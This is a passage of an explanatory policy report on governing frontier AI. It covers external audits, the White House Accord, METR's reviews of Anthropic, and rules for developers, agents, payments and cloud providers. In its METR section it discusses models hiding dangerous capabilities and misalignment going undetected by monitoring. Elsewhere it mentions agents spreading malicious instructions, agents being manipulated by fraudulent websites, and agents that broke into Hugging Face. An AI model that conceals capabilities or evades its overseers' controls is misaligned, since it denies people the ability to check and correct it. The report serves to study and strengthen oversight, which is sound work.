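| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Conclusions about risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
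| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of systems and processes | Greater confidence in company-wide conclusions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Checks whether the company is deceiving the auditor | A finding that rules out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

At the two levels feasible today, an auditor could miss a determined deception. A company might answer every question truthfully but never mention a second project. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game them.

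AAL-2 matters because it covers the whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws conclusions about the whole company. For example, an auditor might find that a released model's filters work well without learning that the company's own researchers use a stronger model with no filters.

Companies could give auditors deep access without making their secrets public. Part of the audit team could read sensitive files on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise material that no outsider may see. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers on similar terms.

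### The White House Accord

External audits became an official, though voluntary, commitment on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the people who signed: Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Microsoft, which also trains large models, is not on the list. The accord has four layers:

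1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

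The first layer covers training, so the accord also applies to models that a company never releases. The third layer is narrow. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", so a weak filter that works as its designers planned would pass.

An auditor also can't report a breach of a rule that doesn't exist. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on the company's internal use of models. If he is right, an audit against the framework alone would not cover that use.

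The accord has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* points out that it does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*) and suggested that about ten people would oversee the effort (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text allows that Congress or regulators might later turn the four steps into law.

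A public promise can have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has for years used the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices, against companies that broke their privacy promises. A company that told customers an independent auditor was checking its controls, when it had no auditor, could face a similar case. Investors could also sue a listed company over a false statement that affected its share price. Both kinds of case require a fairly specific falsehood, and a court would struggle to decide whether a claim to have "robust" controls was false.

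The companies made the promise more specific on 3 December, when they met the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last commitment is softer. Reuters quotes it as saying that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

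Anyone will be able to tell whether a company has named an auditor by the new year. But the company can meet that deadline by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. Oddly, the companies will also hire auditors a month before they need to have standards to audit against. This could work well if the auditors help write the standards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria instead of accepting the ones a company has already chosen.

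### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator stays at a company, with access similar to an employee's, while a conventional auditor leaves after reporting. In the September essay that called for pacing, Amodei described embedded evaluators who would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

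Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting auditors and evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty in charge of the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

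Having evaluators continuously present in a company helps most with decisions that leave few records. An evaluator who attends the meeting about a release can hear which objections staff raised and who overruled them, while an auditor who arrives three months later may find only a memo supporting the release. Evaluators could also notice when a company quietly drops a procedure under time pressure.

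Anthropic has also given METR employee-level access, and the size of METR's team drew criticism. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and Krell would treat their work as a pilot. His criticism is fair against any claim to have checked the whole company, but weaker if the six pursue one question, as METR has done so far.

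### METR's October review

METR published two major pieces of work on Anthropic in autumn 2026. Both began before the embedded evaluators' arrangements did, and METR had very different access for each.

| | October review | November study |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the risk from misaligned models low? | How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research? |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | Data on training, computing, staffing and unreleased models, plus surveys and about 15 interviews |
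| Anthropic's power over the text | Could veto or redact it | Could redact non-public information |
| Redactions | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review covers a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) on whether its models might act against people's wishes in high-stakes settings. Anthropic built its case from eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning dangerous abilities they hide. Others are that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if it had.

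In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

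METR's reason for agreeing that risk is low matters as much as the agreement. If good alignment training kept the risk low, the next model might be safe for the same reason. But limited capability keeps risk low only until models become more capable, and METR's November study found that Anthropic's models were gaining capability about twice as fast as before.

The review also shows that even modest access can add useful evidence. Anthropic's internal report contained examples missing from the public version, which led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Still, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from a document that Anthropic had written, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the argument was coherent, but could not check it against the underlying records.

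### How METR measured Anthropic's progress

The November study went much further. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. For its main measurement, METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index against time, then divided the rate of increase since October 2025 by the rate before. METR's central estimate of this ratio is 1.9, which would match, for example, a change from 10 points a year to 19.

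The 95% confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, understates the uncertainty because it takes the method of analysis as given. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4, below the interval. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster by comparison. The index consists of tasks with clear answers, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work.

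Staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. For example, if a project is half coding and half waiting for experiments, making the coding 12 times as fast cuts the total time to 54% of what it was, so the project speeds up only about 1.8 times.

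METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9, higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had reported when it released Haiku 5.5, because METR could include three newer models that only Anthropic's staff had used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone could still argue from the public models alone that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

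METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outside tests could hardly have supported that finding, because it depends on how fast research was going inside the company at the time.

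### What the redactions hid

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It had also kept the right to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

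Readers can therefore check only part of the study. An outsider can roughly estimate the rate of progress, which rests partly on public models. But the estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up depends on what else changed inside Anthropic, as does METR's statement that it saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR had little confidence in its conclusion about them because its view had changed several times during the study.

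Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster. That danger is real, because a study that explained exactly how Anthropic doubled its pace might have sped up the race it was meant to inform people about.

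His argument applies to publication, though, not to every kind of sharing. A second group of evaluators could read the same evidence under the same confidentiality terms and say whether they reached the same conclusions. This would be particularly useful here because much of the redacted evidence, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations. Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving full reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and a summary to the public.

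Redactions are also easier to check than omissions. For its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a February report that had no specific redactions to assess. That report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised, and METR did not review whether leaving out the details was appropriate. A company could therefore make few redactions and still withhold most of the evidence.

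### Who pays the auditor

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to models and free tokens. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, so a harsh report could cost Accenture other business as well as the evaluation contract. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

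In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after years of misleading accounts that Andersen had approved. In 2002, Congress responded with a law that bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. Andersen's need to protect a valuable reputation did not prevent the failure, so Accenture's reputation is limited reassurance too.

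The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% did. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited responded by cutting their pollution.

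Some of this would transfer to AI. Companies could pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators. Random assignment is less promising because few organisations are qualified, and repeating a measurement is harder when the question is whether a company's safety argument is convincing. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the central fund would achieve alone.

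### Who chooses, and how close they are

If companies choose their auditors, they can shop around for a lenient one. Suppose a company has a flaw that each auditor has an 80% chance of finding. If the company quietly tries five auditors and publishes only the report it likes best, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) that at least one misses the flaw. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this, along with disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

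Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they review. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. He adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has.

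The November study, which came out seven weeks later, weakens the first of these objections. It reported that Anthropic had doubled its pace while Amodei was calling for a slowdown and the company was preparing to sell shares, and that a public report had understated the change. A captured reviewer would have been unlikely to publish that. thezvi also notes that METR's team had not expected the substantial acceleration it found.

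The objection about authority is much stronger. METR's most valuable asset is access, and it needs the companies' goodwill to get more. It is also reviewing much of the industry. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk from agents used inside those companies. Having one reviewer makes the companies easier to compare, but a blind spot in its methods would affect every review. Strict rules against social ties could make this worse in the short run, because they would disqualify many people who understand the technology.

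### Who may publish

A veto is more worrying for readers than a redaction, because they may never learn that a blocked review existed. If reviewers write ten reports, four of them unfavourable, and companies block three of those four, the public sees six favourable reports out of seven, or 86%, when the true share is 60%. Anthropic had a veto over the October review and, to its credit, did not use it, but a promise not to have a veto would be better evidence than a record of not using one. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future.

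Companies need some chance to comment, so that they can correct factual errors and stop an evaluator from accidentally publishing a security weakness. A reasonable compromise would let the company propose redactions within a fixed period. The evaluator would always keep the right to publish its conclusions, say how much the company removed, and state what it could not examine.

### After a bad finding

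In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, which METR assessed in an updated review. METR (2026) published both versions of the review, explained the differences, and said it expected the public report to change accordingly. Anthropic responded to the criticism, but METR had no means of compelling it to do so.

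After the November study, McCandlish promised a report on Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, and new safety and security steps. Later that month, Anthropic announced the six-week delay to its next model. The timing doesn't prove that METR's findings caused the delay, and Anthropic alone decided how much to do in response.

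Even official bank supervisors can find problems and fail to get them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The supervisors had legal powers that no AI evaluator has, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had been too slow to use them.

Under the accord, a bad finding goes to a committee of the company's board. An independent committee can dismiss executives or delay a release, but its members also answer to shareholders, who may lose money from a delay. The accord does not require the auditor to tell the government or the public. A rule could require the auditor to do so when a serious problem remains unresolved after, say, 30 days. The rule could also commit the company in advance to stop using a model internally until the auditor confirms a fix.

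Someone would also have to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States and can punish them. Its inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39% of those inspected in 2024. The inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct, so these figures don't measure how often the accounts were wrong. But financial auditors have decades of detailed standards and records designed for auditing, and the auditors that AI companies hire by 31 December will have neither.

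## Rules for organisations, applications, agents and cloud providers

The White House accord applies to the six companies that signed it. A law needs a general test for whom it covers, and the main laws so far base that test on the amount of compute used to train a model. Goemans and colleagues propose also placing duties on organisations, applications, agents and cloud providers, to address gains that don't come from the model itself.

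| What the rule covers | What could trigger a duty | What a regulator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Yearly AI revenue or research spending | The company's risks, incidents, security and internal use of models |
| Application | Much greater ability than the base model in a dangerous field | Test results for the finished product |
| Agent | An action that affects others, such as a payment | Who authorised the action, and within what limits |
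| Cloud provider | Unusually heavy or suspicious use of rented chips | Who the customer is and how much computing they used |

### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

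They think training compute is a poor trigger for regulation. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Legislators would also have to decide whether to count the compute that produced a model's training data, or the compute wasted when a run crashed. Companies could exploit these counting rules to stay just below the threshold. A law that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. Yearly spending is easier for legislators to follow and changes more slowly than training methods.

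Some risks also have little to do with any one model. A company might let a foreign state steal a training method, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can quickly make a safe product dangerous. It makes more sense to regulate medicines one by one, because what a manufacturer does after a medicine leaves the factory rarely makes that medicine riskier.

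Under this approach, a developer might have to report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or deploying, so nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. The reports would also cover models that never go on sale, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

A company could try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to fail because courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and because an attempt would be obvious among the few companies working at the frontier.

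### Anthropic's combined trigger

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, certify each year that they had followed their own safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days. The risk reports would include internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones.

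The table applies four rules to three invented developers.

| Developer | California's SB 53 (10^26 FLOP) | EU presumption (10^25 FLOP) | Ball and Ramakrishnan | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: 3×10^25 FLOP, $200 million on research, $50 million in revenue | No | Yes | No | No |
| Large company with efficient models: 8×10^24 FLOP, $3 billion on research | No | No | Yes | No |
| Large company: 6×10^25 FLOP, $3 billion on research | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

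The start-up's model is well above Anthropic's compute threshold, but the company is too small to be covered. On chips that each sustain 4×10^14 operations a second, its training run takes about 21 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $42 million, so the start-up could do more than 20 such runs a year without spending $1 billion. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, an equally capable model would need only about 8×10^23 FLOP two years later and cost little more than $1 million. None of the four rules would then automatically cover a small company that trained it.

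Anthropic's rule also does not cover the large company with efficient models, which has plenty of money but no model above 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less compute and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later. It wants the agency to review the criteria at least once a year. Until the criteria change, Ball and Ramakrishnan's simpler trigger is the safer way to cover such companies.

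Open-weight models are harder to regulate. Suppose a covered company publishes a model's weights, and a small group spends $2,000 on fine-tuning that weakens the model's refusals, then gives the result away. The group has no revenue and almost no research budget, so neither financial test covers it. The original company still has to file reports, but it can't monitor or withdraw the copies. Anthropic's framework would let the agency restrict access to a model already in use in extreme cases, but that wouldn't affect copies on other people's computers.

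Goemans and colleagues accept that rules for organisations work poorly here. Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise say they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier, but they argue that frontier companies would still need rules of their own.

### When an application needs its own tests

Goemans and colleagues would not impose new duties on most application makers. A language-learning app or a customer-service chatbot rarely does anything dangerous that its base model could not, and laws on product liability, consumer protection and personal data already apply to it. A further duty may be justified when a product is much more capable than the model inside it. If a model with ordinary tools completes a simulated cyberattack in 20% of attempts and a security product built on it succeeds in 60%, the model developer's test result is a poor guide to what the product can do. The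 product's maker knows the scaffold best and is best placed to test it and add safeguards.

Such a duty would close the gap that better scaffolds open after release by giving the regulator test results for the system people actually use. The model's developer could help by explaining what its own tests did and did not cover.

It is hard to identify the makers the duty would cover among a very large number of companies. Building a scaffold doesn't require a large data centre, so there is no obvious physical sign of one. The duty would apply when a scaffold brings a large gain over the base model, but that gain shows up only in the kind of test the duty is meant to require. A product can also become subject to the duty overnight when its maker switches to a newer model.

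A legislature could start by using a product's intended purpose to decide whether it needs testing. Goemans and colleagues say testing matters most in coding, machine-learning research and cybersecurity. Makers of products for those purposes could briefly compare each product with its base model, then run full tests if it outperformed the base model by more than a set margin. This would miss general-purpose agents that happen to be good at hacking, and makers who misdescribe their products.

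Rules on how people use AI can also apply too broadly. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects decisions such as hiring. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a business might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also worries more that regulation will slow applications of AI than that it will miss important risks in them. But his main example is new medicines waiting for approval, and the argument is much weaker for a product that finds ways into computer networks.

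### Identifying and limiting agents

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared systems that would operate outside AI agents and leave the agents unchanged. They compare these systems to licence plates and traffic lights, which make roads safer without retraining drivers. Most of their proposals apply to agent instances, which are individual running copies, each with its own user, memory and tools. Two instances of the same model can behave differently and work for different people, so a rule for the model can't distinguish between them.

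Each agent instance could have a unique identifier, linked to a person or company that can answer for its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and reveal it only when, for example, a court needs it. Certificates attached to the identifier could state which tools the agent may use or how much it may do without approval.

Other measures would limit what an agent does. An oversight layer would hold certain actions until a person or a trusted program approved them. Websites could give agents a separate channel from the one people use. If agents began spreading malicious instructions to one another, a website could close their channel without interrupting its human users. If harm occurred anyway, incident reports would help trace it, and a rollback system would reverse what it could.

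These measures address harms between agents and uncertainty about whose agent did something. They work best when the other party can refuse to deal with an unidentified agent. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer for a bad purpose has no reason to identify it. Identifiers also create privacy risks and could deter whistleblowers who rely on anonymity.

Certificates can be worse than useless if nobody checks the certifier. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. A 2009 study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Rollbacks also have a drawback, because people may supervise agents less carefully if mistakes are easy to undo.

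Investigators may be able to trace some unregistered agents. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes tracing them with canaries, distinctive pieces of content placed where the agent will read them. The company that supplies the agent can then search its records for the canary and find the account. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to avoid detection, and a version that survives paraphrasing still worked when people did. With a method like this, Hugging Face might have learned sooner whose agents were in its systems. The method depends on the supplier's records, so it would not help with an open-weight model on someone's own machine.

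### One purchase from start to finish

Payments are a good test of these ideas, because a seller and a bank both need to know that a customer authorised an agent. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this, and gives the example of an agent that buys tickets in limited supply the moment they go on sale. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the steps. Suppose a user wants two concert tickets for at most $150 each and will be asleep when sales open.

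1. The agent drafts two authorisations, called mandates, one for what it may buy and one for what it may pay. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model, shows them to the user, who signs them. They contain the price limit and a key that ties them to this agent, and should expire as soon as is practical.
2. When sales open, the agent chooses the tickets, and the seller signs a record of the order and its price.
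3. The agent signs a final version of each mandate. A hash ties both to the seller's record, so nobody can attach them to a different order.
4. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment mandate against the user's limits. If it passes, the company releases a payment credential for this order.
5. The seller checks the purchase mandate against the order and the user's limits, and the seller's payment processor checks that the credential belongs to the order.
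6. The seller and the processor issue signed receipts. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what the user allowed and what each party saw.

AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker. If a fraudulent website persuaded the agent to pay $400 a ticket, the checks in steps 4 and 5 would block the purchase, because ordinary code compares the price with the limit regardless of what the website told the agent. But if the user's instructions left out the date, the agent could buy tickets for the wrong night and pass every check.

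Lawyers expect disputes of this kind. In *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, Wagner and Mushahwar imagine a consumer who asks for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair they would never have chosen. Good records could prove that the agent stayed within its limits and still not settle who should bear the loss. AP2's specification doesn't cover how to handle disputes, store records or delegate a purchase from one agent to another. AP2 also sends nothing to a regulator, and a valid mandate doesn't show whether anyone tested the agent's model for safety.

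### What is in use in 2026

Parts of such a system already operate. Payment Expert (2026) describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which shows a merchant that an apparent bot is a trusted agent. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay, which the e-commerce company Shopify uses in its Shop Pay service, verifies that the buyer authorised the agent.

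Few people buy things this way yet. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, said on the company's third-quarter earnings call that the market was in its "early days" and that volumes were growing every week but were not yet significant. According to Forrester, OpenAI announced in March that it was closing Instant Checkout, its system for purchases in ChatGPT. Business News This Week's *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce* reports that Visa opened its testing programme to merchants and payment processors in November, with more than 140 participants.

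Common standards are further off. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets standards for passwordless login, began work on rules for agents in April, using AP2 and a Mastercard system called Verifiable Intent as starting points. Realtid's *Betaljättarnas drag*, a Swedish report, describes a plan by Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International to recognise one another's approved agents. Every agent would be traceable to a validated operator, cardholder or business. The companies have not given a timetable or technical specification, or said who is liable for a mistaken purchase.

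American Express has partly answered that last question for its own network. It has promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*. The promise gives users a reason to prefer registered agents, which an identifier alone cannot do.

Card networks also act somewhat like regulators. In Business Standard's *In an AI world, compromised security will lead to fraud*, the Mastercard executive Matthew Driver says the company monitors 18 or 19 variables, and that agents which violate its performance requirements could face a review or penalties. Mastercard has this power because agents need a payment network to buy things. Agents that write code or send messages have no equivalent gatekeeper. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need to buy anything, so a payment registry would not have stopped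 them.

### What cloud providers can detect

When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented chips, the model's developer can't see that use, but the cloud provider knows who is paying and how much computing they use. Rules for cloud providers could therefore address gains from extra inference, which rules for developers mostly don't cover. Goemans and colleagues consider three methods.

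Cloud providers would check customers' identities, as banks do, before renting them large amounts of computing power. Critics have objected that this would conflict with other laws, such as those on privacy.

Providers could also look for unusual patterns of computing. This might work for tasks that are easy to misuse and benefit from a lot of inference, such as searching software for flaws. But a security company checking its own software could produce much the same pattern as an attacker. The provider would need to know that the pattern is rare among honest customers, and Goemans and colleagues are unsure that it is or will remain so.

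Content checks are the most direct way to look for dangerous use. When a customer uses a model that the provider hosts, an automated filter could keep records only if it finds strong signs of particular misuse, such as work on a dangerous pathogen. A customer who rents bare chips and installs their own model is much harder to check. Secure hardware can make this harder still, because the encryption that lets a company prove which model it runs can also hide a customer's work from the cloud provider. Researchers would need better ways to check encrypted work without revealing it, and even then the cost and legal risk might be too high.

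The methods are more promising together. Suppose 20 of a provider's million customers are misusing models. A filter for unusual computing that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 16 misusers and about 10,000 legitimate customers. If a content filter with the same error rates then examined only the flagged customers, about 13 misusers and 100 legitimate customers would remain, few enough for people to review. This assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes. In practice, a legitimate security or biology company might trigger both, so the provider would also need to know which customers have a good reason for such work.

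Customers can avoid rules on cloud providers by using their own chips or a provider in a country without such rules. A small model such as Qwen3-4B may not need the cloud.

Lawmakers have mostly left cloud providers out of AI legislation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on model developers. SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered companies that provide compute. The law firm King & Spalding describes a newer package in the US Senate that would impose federal oversight on frontier models and the data centres that support them. Its central proposal would give the National Security Agency access to the models, which is different from checking a cloud provider's customers.

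### Protection whatever the source

Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses, and even if they use none. Goemans and colleagues call this societal resilience, and their example is screening by companies that make DNA to order. The company compares a requested sequence with known hazards before making it, and can check who the customer is if it finds a match. Even if an AI model explains how to do something dangerous, a person who lacks the physical material still has to obtain it.

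Suppose half of all attackers use models with safeguards that stop 90% of them, and the other half use models with none. The safeguards stop 45% of attackers overall. If DNA screening independently stops 80% of those who remain, 11% of all attackers get through. These numbers are invented, but they show why a defence outside the model is valuable when open-weight models are widespread.

The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use DNA suppliers with robust screening, but it doesn't cover privately funded customers. Anthropic's framework would require screening by all suppliers and by makers of benchtop machines that produce DNA in a customer's own laboratory. They would have to screen for predicted hazards as well as known ones, because a list of known sequences can't include a new design.

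For cybersecurity, Anthropic similarly wants governments to fund the people who handle reports of software flaws so that they can deal with 10 to 100 times as many, each within seven days. The PHP emergency suggests that this money would be well spent. Other measures, such as stockpiles of protective masks, are also useful against natural epidemics. But many take years to build, and Anthropic concedes that plans for surviving a loss of control over AI are much less developed. The public would also pay for much of this, including protection against harms that AI companies' own products make more likely.

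### Whether these rules are premature

Critics can reasonably object that most of these rules are not ready. Company rules may turn into box-ticking, application makers are too numerous and varied to supervise, and cloud monitoring faces unsolved legal and technical problems. A regulator that attempts everything at once could spread its few experts too thin. Overlapping rules might also cost companies a lot and leave it unclear who is responsible.

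Rules can also favour large companies. A licence that costs $5 million a year to maintain is 0.5% of a $1 billion research budget but 25% of a $20 million one. High spending thresholds like Anthropic's avoid this by exempting small developers, but they also leave the efficient start-up uncovered. The danger is greater when established companies write the rules. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* describes Visa and Mastercard competing to control how agents get permission to pay. A new agent maker may have little choice but to accept their terms.

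The US government is considering a self-regulatory body for AI. According to the legal publication Lawfare, its rules would be legally binding on every frontier developer. Critics fear that the industry would capture the body or that it would stifle development. Lawfare argues that careful design and a supervising agency could limit both dangers.

Goemans and colleagues reply that they do not expect every measure to be practical now, and that some obstacles may prove insurmountable. But if governments wait until model-level governance has clearly failed, they will have nothing ready to replace it. This is a good argument for research and trials, but a weaker one for imposing all the duties immediately. Company reporting and DNA screening need little new technology, so legislators could require them soon. Before legislators require cloud monitoring, providers could measure how often the computing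 patterns of known attackers differ noticeably from those of ordinary customers.
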